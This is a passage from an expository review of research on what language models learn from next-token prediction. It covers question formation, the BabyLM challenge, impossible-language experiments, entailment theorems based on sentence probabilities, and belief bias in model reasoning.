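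Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this happens because a next-token predictor has to predict the whole sentence. The linear rule is simpler for predicting only the first word of a question, but a grammar with phrases may be the simplest description of everything else. They compared the two kinds of grammar by weighing how simple each was against how well it fitted the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar did better, but not in a case where the linear grammar did. This correlation doesn't show that a network compares grammars during training.

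One alternative also predicted from left to right, but its training loss covered only the output sentence. It matched ordinary next-token prediction on German questions and passives, but its best average on English questions was 60%. Computing the loss on every token therefore seems helpful but not always necessary.

These artificial languages have very few words and are designed to have phrase structure. The training data also included sentences whose subjects contain relative clauses, such as *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*, which the networks had to copy but never turn into questions. Real speech to children is messier. In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained next-token predictors on CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, and found that the models' questions fit the linear rule better than the hierarchical one.

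### Both rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues also switched off some of the networks' attention heads and left the remaining weights unchanged. Attention heads are components of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another, and these networks typically had 48.

Partway through training, one network formed only 30% of the new questions correctly. Researchers used 100 examples of the new questions to choose which attention heads to keep, and found a part of the network that formed all the new questions correctly. With a different choice of heads, accuracy on the new questions fell to 0%, while accuracy on the familiar ones stayed at 100%. So the same network contained one part that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule.

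The search used some of the answers, so it might have created the hierarchical rule instead of finding it. To check, the experimenters ran the same search on untrained networks, and it failed. In trained networks, the linear part appeared after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical part after about 9,000, when the whole network still got only 5% of the new questions right. Both parts remained for most of training, even as the network's overall behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule.

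The experimenters then added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, on top of the original 100,000. After that, they could no longer find a linear part, even after trying 128 search settings. Adding examples that fit only the linear rule had the opposite effect.

A network can therefore score high on familiar sentences even though parts of it follow incompatible rules. The intervention shows which components are enough to follow each rule, but not how they represent phrases. The search found neither part in networks with a single head per layer, which averaged about 70% on the new questions.

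Futrell and Mahowald use results like these against what they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the argument that language models can't learn grammar because they are statistical systems trained on strings. That argument began with Chomsky's objection to much simpler models, which predicted each word from the previous few. Futrell and Mahowald point out that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical, and that children's input doesn't mark phrases either. They are right that training on strings doesn't limit a network to surface patterns, but as the walrus questions show, we still have to test whether a given network has learned more than those patterns.

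### Rare constructions and child-sized corpora

A model that has read trillions of words may simply have seen most of the patterns that linguists test. To check this, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained models on a small corpus from which they had removed phrases like *a beautiful five days*, which are odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. The models still gave these phrases higher probabilities than scrambled versions such as *a five beautiful days*. Removing other related phrases suggested that the models had generalised from more common ones like *a few days*.

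In his poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, Chomsky claims that children must be born with constraints specific to language, because what they hear is compatible with many grammars, yet they all arrive at essentially the same one. A network without such constraints would be a serious counterexample if it learned human-level grammar from only as much language as a child hears.

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, entrants train language models on limited text. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, and BLiMP is a standard test. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the best entries and related studies, and found that models trained on developmentally realistic text generally do worse than people on tests of syntax. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects, and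 presenting simple sentences before complex ones didn't consistently improve results.

The training conditions are also more generous than the word limits suggest. Earlier rounds did not limit the number of passes over the text, and the 2025 round allowed ten, so a model on the larger track could process a billion words. Only 58% of the standard corpus from the second round is transcribed speech. Entrants may supply their own text, and the second round's winner trained on equal parts of the official corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. Only about 10% of the winner's training text was speech to children.

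The winners of the third round, in 2025, are weak evidence about next-token prediction for another reason. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the top system for language tasks on the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The winner on the larger track used a related method. Bazin and colleagues question whether such models suit the study of children at all, since speakers have to produce sentences and masked models aren't built to do that. The surprisal of next-token models also predicts people's reading times, which makes these models the more natural comparison. For the fourth round, in 2026, the organisers have added a multilingual track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, according to their call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

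BabyLM therefore hasn't yet produced the counterexample. Its results don't show that human learners need innate grammar either, because children also learn from gestures, visible objects and other people, which the main tracks leave out.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that language models learn humanly impossible languages just as easily as possible ones. An impossible language has rules that no human language seems to use, such as putting a word exactly four words after the verb. If people can't learn such languages and models can, the models lack the biases that guide human learning.

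Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training copies of GPT-2 from scratch, some on English and others on systematically altered English. They shuffled the words in some versions, reversed all or part of each sentence in others, and moved a marker of verb agreement several positions past the verb in the "hop" versions. They tracked perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on unseen text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions.

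Bowers and Mitchell (2025) interpret the same results differently in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They argue that only two of the languages were much harder to learn than English, both for uninteresting reasons. One shuffled words at random, so it had no word order to learn. The other used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many languages at once. Several other impossible languages were almost as easy as English, and Bowers and Mitchell consider that enough to rule out language models as models of human language learning. Futrell and Mahowald, who disclose that they co-authored the 2024 study, answer that every altered language was harder than English.

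Later figures for languages of the same kinds show that both descriptions can be true. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and fine-tuned larger models on such languages. The table shows how much perplexity rose compared with the matching unaltered English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
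| Whole sentence reversed | +1.1% | −0.5% | not given |
| Part of sentence reversed | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Marker moved four words | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |

Every altered language is harder for GPT-2 to learn, as Futrell and Mahowald say, but reversing the sentences makes learning only slightly harder. Moving the marker four words had a substantial effect, which neither of Bowers and Mitchell's explanations accounts for. By contrast, moving it four tokens raised perplexity by only 8.1%.

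The larger models mostly show smaller gaps, which Jia and colleagues attribute to size. But Llama and Qwen had learned ordinary English before training on the altered versions, so they may have learned each alteration as a code for ordinary English. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the earlier training.

The next-token objective itself gives possible languages no advantage over impossible ones made by reversible changes. Reversing a sentence, or applying a fixed shuffle to it, loses no information, because anyone who knows the rule can undo it. The altered text therefore has the same entropy as the original, and a perfect predictor would reach the same loss on both. Any gap in loss comes from the limits of the network and its training. Random shuffling, however, adds unpredictability that no learner could remove, so even a perfect predictor would do worse on it.

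Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the test to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with six altered versions of each. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on each original and altered version, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. The real language had lower average perplexity during training in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892), and in most cases the two learning curves were nearly the same.

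The results varied with the alteration. When Ziv and colleagues swapped neighbouring words, the real language did better in eight of nine cases. When they reversed whole sentences or swapped the first and third words, it did better in only two of nine. Across the other three alterations, it did better in 16 of 27. These counts give a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

They also tested whether real languages resemble one another more than they resemble their own altered versions, and found that the languages did not. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder than every altered version of the other seven languages. But even a perfect predictor would fail this test, because real languages differ in how predictable their text is, while a reversible alteration leaves predictability unchanged.

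Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues, and used different training settings and a different amount of text. They accept that these choices could reverse the order of the curves, but argue that a real learning bias shouldn't depend on them. That seems reasonable for a claim about languages in general, though it doesn't show that the English result was wrong.

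Researchers have also tested language models on languages that are merely unusual. Languages that put the verb before its object, like English, overwhelmingly have prepositions, while those that put the object first, like Japanese, tend to have postpositions. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, altered English and Japanese to break five such patterns, one at a time. The models often learned the altered versions more slowly, but on some measures they eventually did about as well as on the originals. Xu and colleagues suggest that general learning biases may partly explain why human languages follow these patterns.

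However, the software that altered the text made mistakes. In a checked sample of the English change to "be" and what follows it, the software had found only 54% of the cases it should have changed. Such mistakes make a text less predictable, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain some or all of the slower learning.

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose using a network's successes and failures to work out its biases, then changing the network to match people better. For example, they suggest weakening its nearly perfect memory for earlier words, which might make it favour rules that link nearby words. They also discuss Tim Hunter's 2025 criticism that the original experiments never compared an impossible rule with one based on phrases. The unaltered control for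 the hop languages places a marker directly after the verb, which doesn't require knowledge of phrases.

Futrell and Mahowald support this programme and reject the idea that a useful model must learn only possible languages. They think the success of language models weakens the claim that learners need strict language-specific biases, though learners may still have softer innate ones. They also doubt that people would pass the test. In a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Ziv and colleagues cite the same study because it also found that people used different brain regions for possible and impossible rules. On that evidence, a network that learns both kinds of language equally fast doesn't necessarily learn differently from people.

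## Recovering entailment from sentence probabilities

Someone who writes *I have two cats* is unlikely to continue with *I don't have a cat*, because that would contradict the first sentence. *I have a cat* is also unlikely, because the reader already knows it. *One is orange* is consistent with the first sentence and adds something new. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* to explain how text can carry information about meaning. If writers avoid contradicting and repeating themselves, entailment affects which sentences occur together, and a model that predicts text well has to match that pattern.

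Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that linguists could use data on which sentences occur together to build a theory of meaning. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers in conversation try to be truthful and to say as much as the listener needs but no more. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen formalized these ideas in 2022. They proved that if a particular kind of speaker produces the text, one can calculate which sentences entail which from the probabilities a perfect predictor of that text would give.

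### Speakers who say true things at random

The simplest speaker in their work picks each sentence uniformly at random from all true sentences, regardless of what she has already said. If $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$, then for this speaker $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy)=p(xx)$.

In a possible world where $x$ and $y$ are both true, the speaker is as likely to say $x$ and then $y$ as to say $x$ twice, because all true sentences are equally likely. If $x$ is true but $y$ is false, she never says $y$. Averaged over all possible worlds, $p(xy)$ therefore never exceeds $p(xx)$, and any difference comes from worlds where $x$ is true and $y$ is false. When $x$ entails $y$, there are no such worlds, so the two probabilities are equal.

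Suppose a speaker is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two. Her language has three ordinary sentences: A (*I have at least two cats*), B (*I have at least one cat*) and C (*I have no cats*). It also has an end sign, which closes the text and counts as true in every world.

| Number of cats | What she can truthfully say | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, end | 1/2 |
| 1 | B, end | 1/2 |
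| 2 | A, B, end | 1/3 |

She can say A only if she has two cats, so $p(AA)=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac1{27}$. The calculation for $p(AB)$ is the same, so A entails B. In the other direction the probabilities differ:

$$p(BB)=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac{13}{108},\qquad p(BA)=\tfrac1{27}=\tfrac{4}{108}$$

The missing 9/108 comes from the world with one cat, where B is true and A is false. Contradictions are easy to find too, because $p(AC)$ is zero.

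The theorem is about inferential competence and doesn't address reference. It doesn't depend on what a cat is, since all the probabilities would be the same if every speaker had always used "cat" to mean a dog.

### Speakers who avoid saying too much

The random truth-teller doesn't mind being redundant. After saying that she has at least two cats, she is as likely to add that she has at least one as to say anything else. A second theorem covers speakers who try to be informative and brief. Having said $x$ in world $w$, such a speaker says $y$ with probability

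$$p(y\mid x,w)\;\propto\;\exp\big(i(y\mid x,w)-c(y)\big)$$

where $i$ is the information that $y$ gives a listener who has already heard $x$, and $c$ is the cost of saying $y$, which is higher for long sentences. A false sentence misinforms the listener, so its information value is negative.

The theorem uses the following score, where \$ is the end sign:

$$\hat E(x,y)=\log\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}-\log\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

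If $x$ entails $y$, the score is zero. Once the listener has heard $x$, saying $y$ tells her nothing new, and neither does ending the text. The choice between them therefore depends only on their costs, which determine the first ratio. Saying $y$ a second time is equally uninformative, so the same two costs give the second ratio the same value. The subtraction cancels the costs, so the score can be computed without measuring them.

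The converse, that a score of zero means entailment, has exceptions, although the original theorem claimed it always holds. When $x$ doesn't entail $y$, the speaker has reason to say $y$ in worlds where it is true and informative, which raises the score, and reason to avoid it in worlds where it is false, which lowers the score. Occasionally these effects cancel. Merrill and colleagues cite a published erratum, according to which the test can wrongly indicate entailment for rare pairs that nearly contradict each other.

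Pairs without entailment can score below zero, although the cats example suggests they should score above it because an informative speaker prefers to say something new. If all the sentences in the three-world example have the same cost and the listener takes each one literally, A followed by B scores exactly zero, as it should, but B followed by A scores about −0.99. A speaker with two cats is twice as likely to open with A as with B, so someone who opens with B probably has only one cat and can't truthfully go on to say A.

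### From exact probabilities to real text

Both theorems need exact probabilities. Estimating them by counting how often each pair of sentences occurs quickly becomes infeasible as sentences get longer. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that this would take about $10^{10}$ training sentences for sentences of four words, roughly the amount of text OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and about $10^{17}$ for sentences of ten words. On their assumptions, each additional word makes a particular sentence about 20 times rarer.

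A language model can do better than counting because it estimates probabilities for sentences it has never seen. A simulation tested this with three possible worlds, seven utterances and up to ten million texts from an informative speaker. Even a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two, separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than raw counts did. This was an easy case, because the artificial speaker matched the theorem's assumptions exactly.

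The score depends on $p(yy)$, the probability that someone writes a sentence and then immediately repeats it. People almost never do this in ordinary language, so a model can estimate $p(yy)$ badly with hardly any effect on its loss. The three researchers therefore expected that language models trained in the usual way might not give reliable entailment judgements.

### The test on real models

Merrill and colleagues tested the score two years later on RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, four large sets of sentence pairs that crowd workers had helped build. The sets ranged from about 2,500 to 393,000 pairs. The researchers reduced the labels to entailment and no entailment. They also generated five smaller sets from templates, each testing one kind of inference. They used the smallest and largest models in six families. GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 are base models, while Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat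 are post-trained.

They measured how well the score separates the two groups without choosing a cutoff, as Hu and colleagues did for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On all four large datasets, scores from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model separated the groups better than guessing and better than a baseline that used only sentence length, though far from perfectly.

Entailed pairs scored higher than the rest. Merrill and colleagues had expected them to score lower, because speakers avoid redundancy.

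The reversal appeared in more than one model. On the large datasets, models that predicted ordinary web text better also separated the pairs better when the experimenters read the score in reverse. They also followed the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a series of base models with saved checkpoints. Its reversed score improved throughout training, rising sharply on three of the datasets after around one billion tokens, or about 500 training steps. Since Pythia is a base model, this improvement came from next-token prediction alone.

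Merrill and colleagues also fitted a small regression that predicted entailment from only the four log-probabilities in the score. The weights on $p(xy)$ and $p(x\$)$ had the reversed signs, and those on $p(yy)$ and $p(y\$)$ were smaller and less consistent. Transformers tend to copy earlier text, so they may overestimate the probability of a repeated sentence, and the smaller weights may compensate for that.

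Contradictions explain some of the reversal, because the group without entailment included them and the original theory also predicts low scores for them. But the result was similar when Merrill and colleagues removed the contradictions and compared entailed pairs only with neutral ones, although the link between a model's quality and its test performance weakened in some cases.

Shared words are a more serious worry. If an entailed sentence reuses more words from the premise than a neutral one does, a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason alone, and a length baseline doesn't rule this out. The template sets help because their two continuations use almost the same words.

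| Inference | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | Original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly original |
| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Reversed |
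| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Reversed |

The last three rows differ in how well they support the reversal. *None of the crops failed* contradicts the first sentence, so both versions of the theory predict a low score for it. *Liam baked Noah* is a strange thing to write after any sentence, and a model could give it a low score just because it is implausible. The passives are the most convincing case, because a model has to keep track of who saw whom to give *Mia was seen* the higher score.

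The connectives look like a clear example of Grice's principles. Someone who has just written that she saw James has little reason to add that she saw James or Olivia. But the mixed pattern makes the score hard to use, because you can't tell whether a high score means entailment or the lack of it unless you already know which direction applies to a given construction. The experiment therefore shows that the probabilities contain information about entailment, but it doesn't provide a general method for extracting it.

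### Why the test works backwards

Merrill and colleagues think the problem most likely lies in the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. To see how redundant people are, they took six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and online answers, and looked for ones in which the first five sentences entailed the sixth. Two automatic classifiers had to agree on each case, and the researchers then removed mistakes by hand.

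The share of sentences that passed both checks ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a news collection. By a rough calculation, a speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce an entailed sentence at most once in about 22,000 sentences. People produced them at least 50 times as often. About 44% of the cases were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, a reviewer complains that a restaurant's oysters were too liquid and tasted more of salt water than of seawater, then says they were disappointing.

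If speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, repeating the first sentence several times before the second should remove the need for further repetition and make the score work in its original direction. Instead, the reversed score worked better than before when the first sentence was repeated five times. Padding the text with blank spaces produced much of the same improvement, so the gain probably came from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

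The explanation they prefer is that an argument or a detailed description makes its conclusion easier to process. An encyclopedia article that argues at length that an extinct reptile belongs to one of two groups, and then that it can't belong to the first, will probably go on to say that it belongs to the second. In their revised theory the cost of a sentence depends on what came before it:

$$\hat E(x,y)=E(x,y)+\Delta(x,y)-\Delta(y,y)$$

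Here $E$ is the original score, and $\Delta(x,y)$ is how much $x$ reduces the effort of processing $y$. If a premise makes its conclusion much easier to process, the entailed pair gets a high score.

This explanation could fit almost any result, because nobody has specified how to calculate $\Delta$. Merrill and colleagues did test one consequence, that irrelevant sentences in the premise should weaken the effect. For example, they put *James lives in Tokyo* between *Olivia lives in Paris* and *Olivia lives in France*, then added more distractors. In all the largest models, the score fell as the number of distractors grew, but results from smaller models were inconsistent. Merrill and colleagues call the evidence weak and acknowledge that the reversal may come from errors in the models' probabilities, not from anything people do.

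The random truth-teller may explain part of the result more simply, since she already produces the reversed direction. Her score is zero when $x$ entails $y$ and negative otherwise, because a sentence that doesn't follow from what she has said may be false, and she never says anything false. Her score for B followed by A is $\log(4/13)$, or about −1.18. The same applies to real writers. Most of what they write next is new, but any particular new sentence competes with a huge number of others and may be false. A particular entailed sentence can therefore easily be more probable than a particular new one, even though entailed sentences are rare overall. The truth-teller can't explain why connectives and numbers go the other way. Those cases seem to need some preference for informative sentences.

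The reversal undermines the claim that real people are similar enough to the second theorem's imaginary speaker for the formula to work on their text. The theorem itself is still correct, apart from the qualification in the erratum, because it is a calculation about that imaginary speaker.

The 2022 work also has a more general result that doesn't depend on the formula. Suppose that whenever two possible assignments of meaning to a language differ in which sentences entail which, they also differ in the probability of at least one text. Then the complete set of probabilities determines entailment. This condition is very weak, and real speakers probably meet it. But the proof doesn't give a method for deriving the entailments from the probabilities, and there may not be a computable one.

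### When words change their value with context

Some languages may also be impossible in principle to learn from a limited amount of text. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved a result of this kind for programming languages in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that nobody could learn what programs do from source code alone. One reply was that code contains clues, such as tests with lines like `assert x == 3`, which raises an error if x doesn't equal 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to be true.

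To see how far such clues can go, Merrill and Goldberg's group imagined a learner with a much better source of information. The learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. It must turn each expression into a representation, using any finite number of queries. A second program then receives two representations and a context, and must decide without further queries whether the expressions are equal in that context. If the second program is always right, the learner has achieved what they call semantic emulation.

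Emulation is possible for any language that is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is 8 in any calculation. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and uses the position of the first that does. The expressions 2+6 and 4+4 get the same number because the search stops at the same string for both. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. It may take impractically long, but the theorem is only about what is possible.

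Variables break strong transparency, since x can be 2 in one program and 5 in another. To prove the negative result, Merrill and Goldberg's group constructed a family of languages identical except for the value of one hidden constant, M, which is either a whole number or infinity. Each program contains a number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M. The learner has to represent the function and the word "True" well enough for a second program to compute, for any n, whether the two are equal.

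If M is infinite, the function equals "True" for every n, so the learner always gets the answer "yes". It must eventually stop asking, perhaps after trying no number larger than 1,000. If M were 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and built the same representations, but the correct answers would differ for every n above 1,000. No finite set of questions can distinguish an infinite M from every finite one, so no learner succeeds for the whole family.

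This task is impossible even for a human programmer with the same information, because no finite series of observations can show that a limit doesn't exist. The definition of emulation also allows no mistakes, however large the numbers get. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find any M in that range with about 20 questions, by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues give an English analogue, a text with an unspecified number followed by the statement that n is less than that number. They say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, but they think a similar limitation probably applies because natural language is more complicated than their example.

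The result is compatible with the later theorems about entailment. A perfect predictor has the probability of every possible text, an infinite amount of information, and the hidden constant could affect some of those probabilities. A learner with finitely many answers lacks that information. Experiments are needed to determine whether an actual network gets close enough to a perfect predictor for the expressions people use.

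### Artificial logic and Superman

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained networks from scratch on an artificial language of logical formulas, which combine T (true) and F (false) with "and", "or" and "not". The training text consisted of 819 million equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). No formula was ever paired with a bare T or F, so the text never directly gave a formula's value.

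The main network was the size of the smallest GPT-2 and was trained on next-token prediction. After training, a probe applied to its internal representations of two new formulas could tell with 98.8% accuracy whether they had the same value. The same probe scored about 50% on an untrained network, so the ability came from training, not the probe. The experimenters also tested the network without a probe by setting a formula equal to a short one with a gap in it, such as (T and __), and checking whether the network gave the equation a higher probability with T or with F in the gap. The network was right 97% of the time on average. In this language, next-token prediction was clearly enough to learn entailment.

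The training text had to include equations people would find pointless. For each equation $a=b$, the experimenters added $b=a$, $a=a$ and $b=b$. Without these additions, the probe's accuracy was 50.5%, which is chance. Adding only $b=a$ didn't help, but adding only $a=a$ and $b=b$ raised accuracy to 92.7%. The entailment score has a similar problem because it uses $p(yy)$, so both methods rely on repetitions that almost never occur in human text. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether a small number of these repetitions would be enough.

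They then changed the language so that it was no longer strongly transparent. In the new version, "not T" also turns every T in the neighbouring part of the formula into F, and "not F" turns every F there into T. The formula ((not T) or (T and T)), which is true in ordinary logic, becomes false because both Ts on the right become F. The probe's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 79.9%, and the average accuracy of direct answers fell from 97% to 91%. A second network of about the same size, trained to fill in hidden symbols, gave direct answers with 95% accuracy on the original language but performed at chance on the altered one.

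So dependence on context made the next-token network perform worse, but it did not make the network fail completely. The loss of strong transparency may not fully explain the drop, because formulas in the altered language also take more steps to evaluate. Unlike the programs with a hidden constant, each complete formula still has a definite value that follows from the rules.

Wu and colleagues use a well-known philosophical puzzle to prove that natural language isn't strongly transparent. Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, yet *Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero* can be true while *Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero* is false. Philosophers call it referential opacity when replacing one expression with another for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. This could never happen if every expression always contributed the same meaning and the meaning of a sentence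 depended only on the meanings of its parts.

To test whether models represent this, the experimenters used pairs such as *She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin* and *She wants to meet the first person in space*. These aren't equivalent, because she may not know that Gagarin went to space. *He speaks Lao* and *He speaks the official language of Laos*, however, are equivalent whatever he knows. The models were the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger version of BERT, a 2018 model trained mainly to fill in hidden words. The experimenters kept only facts that the model could already complete correctly, so that a failure couldn't be explained just by saying the model had not learned the link between Gagarin and space.

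A probe scored 100% on the simple pairs, but it could have done so by detecting verbs like "wants". The experimenters therefore joined the two kinds of clause, as in *He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin*, and changed the description in only one of them. Detecting the verb was no longer enough, and accuracy dropped to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. The experimenters also compared the models' representations without a probe and found no sign that the models treated equivalent pairs as closer in meaning.

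This is fairly weak evidence about what next-token prediction can teach. For GPT-2, the probe used only the representation at the last token of each sentence, and the relevant information might have been elsewhere or in a form that a simple probe can't use. Wu and colleagues also suspect that people without training would often judge the opaque pairs equivalent. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so their failure may not carry over to larger base models.

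## Where inference learned from text succeeds and fails

Sentence probabilities can contain information about entailment even if a model can't use it to reach a conclusion. Models can also make an inference easily when the premises are in the prompt, but fail completely at the same inference when the facts come from separate training documents and remain only through their effect on the model's parameters.

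### Judging the premise or remembering the conclusion

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether models judge what follows from a premise or just whether the conclusion is true. They used two base models, LLaMA (65 billion parameters) and PaLM (540 billion), as well as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tuned on instructions and human feedback. Each prompt included four worked examples, because without them the models did little better than guessing.

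Most of the test pairs state two relations between the same two things. For example, *India exports tons of rice* entails *India exports rice*. The experimenters first had each model label the conclusion true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the relation in the premise with a random one, which could pair the premise *George Bush resided in Texas* with the conclusion *George Bush is a politician from Texas*. According to a manual check, only 9.6% of the new premises entailed their conclusions. But the models labelled a pair as entailment about twice as often when they had labelled its conclusion true as when they had not (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.0 for PaLM and 2.2 for GPT-3.5).

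This mistake is understandable. If you ask someone whether Bush is a Texan politician, given that he resided in Texas, they may well say yes because he is one. But the models had less reason to misunderstand the question, since they had to choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the worked examples explained their answers. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered also changed little.

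Memory can hide how poor a model's inferences are. *Google bought YouTube* entails *Google owns YouTube*, and a model that relies on memory will get this right because it remembers that Google owns YouTube. The reverse entailment doesn't hold, since a company can own something it built itself, but the same model will accept it because it also remembers that Google bought YouTube. In the table, guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100. For the last two columns, the experimenters replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X".

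| Model | Memory helps | Memory misleads | Memory helps, placeholders | Memory misleads, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Hiding the names made all three models better at the misleading pairs, so they had some ability to judge the relation between the sentences. The effect of memory varies a lot between tests. On RTE, an older and broader set of sentence pairs, PaLM scored 87.1 where memory helped and 83.4 where it misled.

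Swapping in other real names made the models miss entailments they had previously recognised. With common names, as in *Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith*, the share of entailments LLaMA recognised fell from 68.4% to 53.7%, and GPT-3.5's share fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. Rare names reduced the shares less, perhaps because the models had memorised less about them.

When the sentences contained placeholders, the models relied more on word frequency. They wrongly predicted entailment 1.6 to 2 times as often when the premise's wording was rarer than the conclusion's. This shortcut often gives the right answer because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as with "sprint" and "run". Like matching a verb to the nearest noun, however, it ignores the relation that makes the answer correct.

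The base models show both tendencies, so McKenna and colleagues trace them to pretraining. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a way to counter the reliance on memory. The model generates versions of the same inference about other things, and the method uses the model's answers to those versions as extra evidence.

### Believable conclusions

People also judge an argument's logic partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Most people can see that this argument is invalid: *All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.* They are more likely to accept it if "are professors" becomes "write essays", although the form is the same.

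In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave new problems of this kind to people and five models. Every model judged arguments more accurately when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. The judgments of Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, both base models, depended mostly on believability and little on validity. The two instruction-tuned models did not differ consistently from the base models.

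Another test used a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule you have to turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. The puzzle becomes much easier if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The five language models tested generally did better than the human participants. Like people, they did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although for two of the models this difference was only marginally significant.

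The models had little trouble with short inferences. When asked to complete *If puddles are bigger than seas, then*, they usually chose *seas are smaller than puddles*, so a false premise doesn't by itself prevent a correct inference.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for these effects. Models may copy the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text. Alternatively, believability may help models predict text, since most conclusions people write down are believable. Training a model on text about ordinary matters that contains no logical mistakes could test this. If models only copy human errors, the effects should disappear. Lampinen and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind but didn't run any.

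### Newer models, negation and quantifiers

These models are old by 2026 standards, but newer models also show belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports it in most of the models tested, on arguments that depend on quantifiers such as "all" and "some". The models were still good at judging formal validity and worse at judging whether a conclusion was plausible, which the paper describes as the opposite of the human pattern.

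Negation has been harder for base models. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-neo and GPT-3 were often insensitive to whether a sentence contained a negation, and that larger models were no better or even worse. Only instruction tuning helped. A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words, so a model that relies on which words go together will treat them alike. But tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so a model seems unlikely to first learn what "not" means at that stage. The base models may have learned more about negation than the tests showed.

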